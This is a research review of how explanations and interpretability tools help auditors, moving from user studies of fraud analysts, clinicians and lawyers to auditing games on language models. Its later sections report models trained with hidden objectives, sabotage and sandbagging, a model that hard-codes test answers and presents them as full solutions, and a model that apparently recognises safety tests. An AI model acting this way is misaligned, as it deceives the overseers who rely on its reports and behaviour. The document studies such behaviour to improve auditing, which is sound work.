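*SpurLens* (2025) measures how much models that handle both images and text depend on a suspected cue. An object detector ranks photographs by whether they contain the cue, and the software compares the model's results at the two ends of the ranking. When people labelled the photographs instead, the measurements for 20 pairs of objects and cues were almost the same (a correlation of 0.988). They only had to say whether the cue was in the picture, which is even easier than the question in *Salient ImageNet*.

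Some of this work also includes fault-free models. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses an automated pipeline on sound recordings to find four faults planted in classifiers. The pipeline clearly named three and described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on fault-free models. With only four faults, though, the true rate of clear identification could be between about 20% and 99%.

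An auditor still has to read the reports such software writes. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a tool that writes reports on a classifier's biases. Its user study covered classifiers trained with and without a gender bias, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each report reflected whether the classifier was biased. A stricter test would give auditors only the reports, ask them which classifier is biased, and count their hits and false alarms.

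## Studies of fraud analysts, doctors, data scientists and lawyers

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people or students. Auditors might do better because checking decisions is their job. Several studies have tested professionals who do similar work, but their task was mostly to decide single cases with a model's help, not to judge the model. An explanation that doesn't help someone decide a case can still help them judge the model, so the results only partly apply to auditors.

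### Eight kinds of Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, reports on 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. Participants reviewed one case at a time, such as a card payment or credit application, and decided whether it was a risk. They saw the case details and the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing.

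The researchers compared eight ways of filling in the features that a Shapley value treats as unknown. They displayed the results of all eight in the same way, so any difference had to come from the numbers in the chart.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the odds with an explanation divided by the odds without one, and 1 means no difference. If people decide 75% of cases correctly without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.19 raises the odds from 3 to 3.57, which is an accuracy of 78%. If they rate their confidence as strong in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that to 51%. It's easy to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, which would give 63% here and overstate the effect.

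| How the method fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Sets them to the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Draws them evenly from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Copies them together from random real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Copies each one from a different real case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Copies them from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
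| Takes them from altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Copies them from cases with model outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The accuracy and confidence figures compare each kind of explanation with no explanation, and the clarity figures compare it with the average explanation. None of the eight kinds reliably improved accuracy, but the margins of error are wide. The best result, 1.19, is compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 1.7, which would change an accuracy of 75% to somewhere between 71% and 84%. The eight results average about 0.95, which is better evidence against a general benefit than the individual results are.

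Three kinds of explanation clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output uncritically. People in their study felt surer without deciding better. However, the figures don't separate confidence in right decisions from confidence in wrong ones, so they don't show that the explanations made people follow wrong scores more often.

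The model's errors had a much larger effect. Each unit of error in the model's score, on the researchers' scale, reduced the odds of a correct decision by 81%. Participants may have followed the score when it was wrong, but cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people.

In the same study, standard quality metrics didn't seem to predict what users thought of an explanation. Setting unknown features to zero gave the best score on a deletion test of faithfulness, but participants rated the resulting charts the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated on few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that people prefer them. These results are a good reason not to advertise a high metric score as proof that users will find a chart clear. They don't show that the metrics are bad measures of faithfulness, since a faithful chart can still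 be confusing.

Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants either. Their odds ratio for accuracy was 0.94, although they took about 12% less time over a typical decision. With only five professionals, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. The estimate also pools five tasks, only one of which concerned fraud, and it compares the two groups' overall accuracy, not how much each gained from explanations. Many participants did have relevant knowledge, though, as 25 of the 37 already knew about Shapley values and 18 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high.

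### A more realistic test changes the answer

Two earlier studies tested the same three professional fraud analysts on payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves most payments below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts mainly review the ones in between.

The first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), used a sample in which half of the payments were fraudulent. The fraud analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment details alone, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and 57% to 60% when they saw an explanation as well. The score seems to have made them less accurate. The explanations may have undone most of that harm, but the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation were not statistically significant.

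Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test under more realistic conditions. They gave the analysts payments they hadn't seen before, of which 15% were fraudulent, as in the real data. Analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also added two placebos, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts judged 500 payments in each condition:

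| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same with SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same with LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
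| The same with random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same with irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 |

TreeInterpreter is another feature attribution tool, made for models built from decision trees.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every payment without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the retailer. With the values they chose, partly after talking to the analysts, it comes to

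$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of legitimate payments blocked}+3\times\text{value of frauds approved}}{4\times\text{value of all legitimate payments}}$$

The 4 stands for the current sale plus expected future sales to the same customer. Blocking a legitimate payment of $100 costs $80 on average, because some customers pay another way and most come back. Approving a fraudulent payment of the same size costs $300. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, which is worse than every result in the table.

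The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations slowed them down again, by 6 to 16 seconds per decision, and didn't significantly improve any measure of their decisions. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Analysts with SHAP or LIME blocked fewer frauds and fewer legitimate payments. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 1.16 with the score alone, 0.95 with SHAP and 1.12 with LIME. The explanations therefore seem to have made analysts more willing to approve payments, not better at recognising fraud. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the small differences in d′ may be due to chance.

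Analysts were again more confident with explanations, without making better decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, but they didn't refer significantly fewer payments to a senior colleague.

The analysts did notice that something was wrong with the placebos. They rated the available information as worse than when they had the same details and score without an explanation. But they didn't refer more payments upwards. That is reasonable for someone who only has to decide about a payment and can ignore a useless chart. An auditor, however, should investigate a chart that attributes a score to the last two digits of an internet address, because either the explanation is false or the model has a serious fault.

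Three analysts are too few to represent a profession. They also worked through the conditions in order, starting with the details alone and ending with the placebos, so practice may explain some of the changes. The two studies differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result for the model's score. Still, the reversal is a reason to be careful with artificial samples. An analyst who expects few frauds may do badly when half of the payments are fraudulent, and an auditor who expects few faulty models could have the same problem in a test where half are faulty.

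### Students checking alerts

Many bank employees check a model's alerts and decide which are real. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied a simplified version of this task. Van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the participants were mainly students and the data didn't come from a bank.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates looked at ten people whom a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year, and judged whether each classification was right. They answered once with only the person's details and the model's confidence score, then again with a SHAP chart. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues ran an equivalence test that ruled out a change of five percentage points in either direction, which is stronger evidence that the chart made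 little difference than the lack of a significant result alone. The true margin may be slightly wider, because the test treated each student's answers as independent. Students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given.

The second experiment avoided that problem by showing all the information at once. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate students in computer or data science who knew the basics of SHAP, judged predictions about which pupils would pass mathematics. The charts again made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants sometimes used what they had read in the charts in the reasons they gave. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people with a chart mentioned absences from school, compared with two of 20 without it.

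In written reflections after the first experiment, some groups said they adjusted the model's confidence score when a bar seemed counter-intuitive. This improves a decision only if the reader's intuition is more accurate than the model on that point. An auditor should note a counter-intuitive bar and test it on other cases rather than just adjust the score.

### Doctors and an obviously biased model

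Doctors' expert knowledge might help them spot a model's bad reasons. Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

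For six of the patients, participants also saw an AI model's ratings of how likely each diagnosis was. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see heatmaps of the parts of the image the model relied on, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. The University of Michigan's report *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia.

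Without any AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, gives the changes from that baseline:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps didn't significantly reduce the harm done by the biased models. Accuracy fell mainly because participants more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the maps to be obvious and had expected people to notice that the model was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness.

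To benefit from the map, a participant had to know that it showed what the model relied on, recognise that bone density is a sign of age, realise that age alone can't establish pneumonia, and then give the model's rating less weight. Participants' diagnoses and treatment recommendations don't show which of these steps failed. The researchers also acknowledge that participants who treat patients may read such maps less well than specialists would. Even so, the result undermines the idea that showing a clinician an accurate heatmap is enough to protect patients.

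### When explanations helped doctors

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported better understanding, 24 of 33 more trust and 23 of 34 better diagnostic decisions. Only six studies tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and two of these had positive results.

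The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared using an AI with explanations to using no AI. In one study that the review lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant. When the maps led the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

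The 51 studies also have quality problems. Thirty-three had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight found that 27 eye doctors often overestimated how well they understood AI displays. In another, 45 emergency doctors used an AI with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work with suspected COVID-19 patients and didn't change their diagnoses. In a third, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI display.

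The most promising results came from displays that help people make comparisons. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a later test with ten clinicians, a display that gave evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. Both studies were small, and the first found only a modest gain. The main study of counterfactual images was larger, with 118 participants, but it is less relevant because they weren't medical experts and the reported benefits were in understanding, trust and satisfaction.

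Two studies of scans for prostate cancer suggest that the type of explanation matters. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists used an interactive tool that explained its results through medical concepts, and they understood it better and scored the scans more accurately. The studies used different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

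A gain in accuracy doesn't always show that clinicians have read an explanation critically. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to follow the advice, even an empty explanation, will raise their accuracy.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) also tested wrong advice. Doctors in a simulated intensive care unit assessed six patients with sepsis and had to prescribe fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. The AI's recommendations were safe in some cases and unsafe in others. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors didn't look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Doctors can't use an explanation to spot unsafe advice if they don't study it, and they have many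 other things to look at while treating a patient.

### Judging a case and judging a model

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants explanations to improve individual decisions, but auditors have different information and a different question. A doctor with one 82-year-old patient sees a single heatmap that highlights the bones. An auditor can compare heatmaps from 200 patients, which makes it much easier to see that the bones are highlighted in everyone over 80, and can then check whether the model's ratings jump at that age.

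Reviewers may also see a misleading selection of cases. The fraud analysts mostly reviewed payments with middling scores, where the model was least certain. Someone who learned about the model only from these payments could miss a feature that decides the clear cases, including those the system rejects without human review.

The studies give auditors reason to be careful. Auditors, like the people studied, have to form a true belief from the display and then act on it. The fraud analysts noticed that the placebo explanations were poor but didn't change their behaviour, and the eye doctors overestimated their understanding. An auditor could make the same mistakes. But the doctors may have learned something about the model even if their diagnoses didn't improve, because a true belief doesn't always change a decision.

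A small addition would make these experiments more informative about audits. After the fraud analysts have reviewed 500 payments, researchers could ask them which features the model relies on, whether each one raises or lowers the score, and whether any of them should not be used in a fraud check. They could then compare the analysts' answers with the results of experiments on the model.

### Data scientists and lawyers

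Data scientists do judge whole models as part of their work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. They concluded that data scientists trust the tools too much and misuse them, and that few participants could accurately describe what the displays showed.

Lawyers may have to decide whether an explanation meets a legal standard. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to human review of certain fully automated decisions and the right to contest them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts about explanations of an invented bank's lending model. Acting as the bank's internal legal adviser, the experts assessed explanations meant for ordinary customers. The researchers contacted about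 30 experts, collected nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews.

Each expert saw a global SHAP chart, which averages the scores of many applicants, and two of three possible explanations of a single refusal. The first was a local SHAP chart for that applicant. The second, from a tool called DiCE, listed altered versions of the application that the bank would accept. The third, from a tool called LORE, gave a rule that led to the refusal and a similar rule that would lead to approval.

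The experts found the global SHAP chart the least helpful. One had "a hunch that the plot is misleading" about whether moving money from savings to a current account would help. Opinions of the local SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and several experts wanted plain text instead of a plot. The experts were evenly split on whether the local chart would help a customer contest a refusal, but most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. A small majority thought the DiCE list would help a customer contest a decision.

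These are opinions about explanations, and the study had no right answers to compare them with. The researchers didn't test whether the expert's hunch about savings was true of the model, or whether those who said they understood a chart could predict a decision. An expert may rate a display as unclear and still read it correctly. Nine people are too few to represent the profession, but their comments show that a legal expert may need training in the tool before using it.

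Some of the experts' judgements were about the purpose of an explanation. One pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The experts gave similar answers whether or not the refusal was correct, and one explained that what mattered was how the model works. Yet they preferred explanations of single decisions to the global chart, perhaps because they were thinking of the customer who would receive the explanation. A single refusal can't show whether the bank treats one group of applicants worse than another, and an average over all applicants can hide the difference. To advise on discrimination, the bank's lawyer would need to compare similar applicants from different groups, and none of the four displays made that comparison.

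## Tests of expert teams and AI agents auditing language models

An auditor can go through a lending model's fixed list of inputs one at a time, but a language model accepts any text, and a fault may appear only on one topic or with one kind of user. Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find such faults. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another group has to find it without being told what it is.

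### From expert teams to AI agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which four teams of researchers tried to find an objective planted in a language model. The objective involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Made-up documents about a University of Oxford study had taught the model that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why. A team might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but to win it had to find the one objective behind dozens of such oddities.

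Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. Because there were only four teams, the true success rate of such teams could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The successful teams could also combine several methods, including searching the training data, so their success doesn't show how much explanations of the model's internals helped.

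People can't usefully repeat an auditing game, because they already know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives this as one reason for using AI agents as auditors. Expert auditors are also scarce, and companies may soon produce models faster than people can audit them. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as one for sending messages to the target model, and chooses its next step after seeing each result. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same point, give a tool to some of them and measure how much it improves their results.

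An agent working alone won the game designed by Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and flagged neither of two sound models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. In a harder auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team at first classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound ones.

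### Three tools for reading activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations contain information that may not appear in the model's answer, but people cannot read them directly.

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of features:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

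Here b is a constant, each d is the fixed pattern of numbers representing one feature, and each a is that feature's strength at this token. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so there are only a few features to read. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at texts that activate it strongly and describes what they have in common. The label can be wrong, and a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for a topic that was rare in its own training data.

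That second problem mattered in the game about reward models, where agents could win with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the made-up Oxford documents, but not with one trained without them. The tool may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating text.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions a model had received. They tested it on 20 models that each hinted at a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

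Oracles also give false answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented content and vagueness as important problems, and its improved training made oracles only marginally more capable. An oracle can also fail to report information that is present, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between an activation containing information and an oracle being able to put it into words. An auditor who asks about a secret loyalty and gets no useful answer shouldn't conclude that the model has none. The oracle's stated confidence may not help either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses evidence that a model's written confidence can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its activations.

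A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs. The other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

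$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, whether or not they are true. The two copies might even have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

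### AuditBench and its 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many tools on 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in whether they learned it from documents describing it or from example conversations, and in how strongly they resist admitting it.

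The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

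| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

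In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. A helper model can write up to 100 varied openings at once, and the agent reads the target's continuations. The three tools with helpers had the highest success rates, even though they need no access to the target's internals. Without the helper, the same techniques brought no improvement.

The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. On models that had learned from documents and resisted admission less strongly, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the models that resisted more strongly, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the conversation-trained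 models with stronger resistance.

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures a hit rate but not a false alarm rate. An agent given a model without a planted behaviour would presumably still submit ten guesses. Even in a successful run, up to nine of the ten guesses may be false, and these don't affect the score. The results therefore show which tools help an agent include the right behaviour among its guesses, but not which tools give it true beliefs without false ones, as perceptibility requires.

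The models can also contain unintended faults. An error in the training data made some of the original models add invented user messages to the end of their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. The figures above come from the repeated experiments.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. In one of these tests, a language model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed towards it. Some tools did well on this test but helped the agent little or not at all, a difference the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap is expected, because a clue is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons for the rest of the gap.

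Agents often left useful tools unused. They never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents could write the start of the target's answer, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. This explains much of the benefit of the helper, which generates many varied prompts in one step.

Noisy output also distracted agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read the summaries of automated test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that agents with only chat almost never raised. The summaries helped agents find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But agents detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60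 without the summaries. The tool that altered activations to encourage honesty did more harm, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

The remaining reason is that agents had evidence but didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder helped them do so with a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. Agents found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Its feature labels mentioned AI governance and regulation, so the agents asked the model about AI policy and saw the bias in its answers.

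Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests, and presented this as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder again produced relevant labels, including one about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the behaviour.

In both cases, the labels identified a topic. That was nearly enough to find the regulation behaviour, because asking about regulation brought it out. To find the programming behaviour, the agent also had to think of giving the model a problem with no solution. Colin and colleagues saw something similar with their fox maps, which showed people the areas a classifier had used but not what it had responded to in them.

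If the sparse autoencoder had no effect, a gap as large as 1 success versus 8 would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from hundreds of combinations of tools and models, so that low probability alone is weak evidence. The agents' follow-up questions are better evidence that the labels helped. Two other tools still worked better on this model, with activation oracles leading to 14 successes in 16 runs and text completion with a helper leading to 15.

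Agents also misread evidence written in plain English. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The test summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for an attempt to please the user. Clearer explanations of a model's internals may therefore not be enough to prevent such errors.

### Ordinary behaviours and three tools without uplift

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

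A user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, its first argument, and then adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses because the names "max" and "min" misled it. When the investigator renamed the arguments "a" and "b", without changing what the program did, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

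Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims for a test of counterfactual simulation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only true claims where the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false claims where it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

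A second AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Each score below is the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The test used three models as readers and 1,294 claims about Gemma.

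| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. Results for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, were similar. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, but the tools still gave no improvement. The result is more convincing because several of the researchers had helped develop the activation oracle and the natural language autoencoder, and so had reason to want the tools to succeed.

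The tools did change the readers' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus became less willing to accept claims in general:

| | Conversation only | With natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (hit rate) | 73% | 63% |
| False claims accepted (false alarm rate) | 26% | 19% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The last two rows follow from the published percentages. The descriptions made Opus less likely to predict that an edit would matter, but no better at identifying which edits did.

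Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the descriptions. These almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only three of the 479 true claims (0.6%) had a description stating that one caused the other. Looking at every token in the conversation, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what a reader could learn from the conversation.

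A description can help by showing that an association doesn't depend on the context. One user pasted code that a decompiler had reconstructed from compiled software, and Gemma misread an odd expression in it as a trick to prevent optimisation. A reader who saw only the conversation thought the surrounding code had caused the error, and that Gemma wouldn't make it if it saw the expression alone. The reader correctly changed its mind after seeing the descriptions, which repeated the same phrase about optimisation at every token of Gemma's explanation and never mentioned where the code came from.

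In another case, the descriptions misled the reader. A user asked about the goals of Twitch streamers without naming any, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, so the reader concluded that Gemma had thought of one and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, the reader had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting and had judged the claim correctly.

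In a third case, the descriptions simply left out the cause, and the reader took this as a sign that the edit wouldn't matter.

### What natural language autoencoders found and what they invented

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results from real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

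In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account.

The tool also helped in the game about reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool but without the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the made-up Oxford documents, they did well without the tool, and adding it brought no benefit.

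Auditors also want to know whether a model has recognised a safety test, since it may then behave better than it would in real use. The descriptions contained signs of this in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never mentioned it in its answers. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Nobody can check these figures against the truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. They generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. They also rose when the researchers adjusted the activations towards recognising a test, and fell when they adjusted them away from it. Auditors can use the figures to compare tests, but not to determine the true share of conversations in which the model had recognised one.

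Many of the details in the descriptions are false. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Training made the descriptions more informative overall, but the share of false claims stayed about the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes instead of relying on single details, to give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, and to check facts against the original text. They also recommend confirming any finding with another method. In their tests, claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred were true more often than those that did not. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than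 deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to identify individual false claims.

These tests covered only claims about the text, which auditors can check by reading it. Auditors need the tool for claims about what the model has represented but not written, and nobody has shown that the same advice works for those claims. Repetition may be a poor guide for them, since the misleading mentions of famous streamers also recurred.

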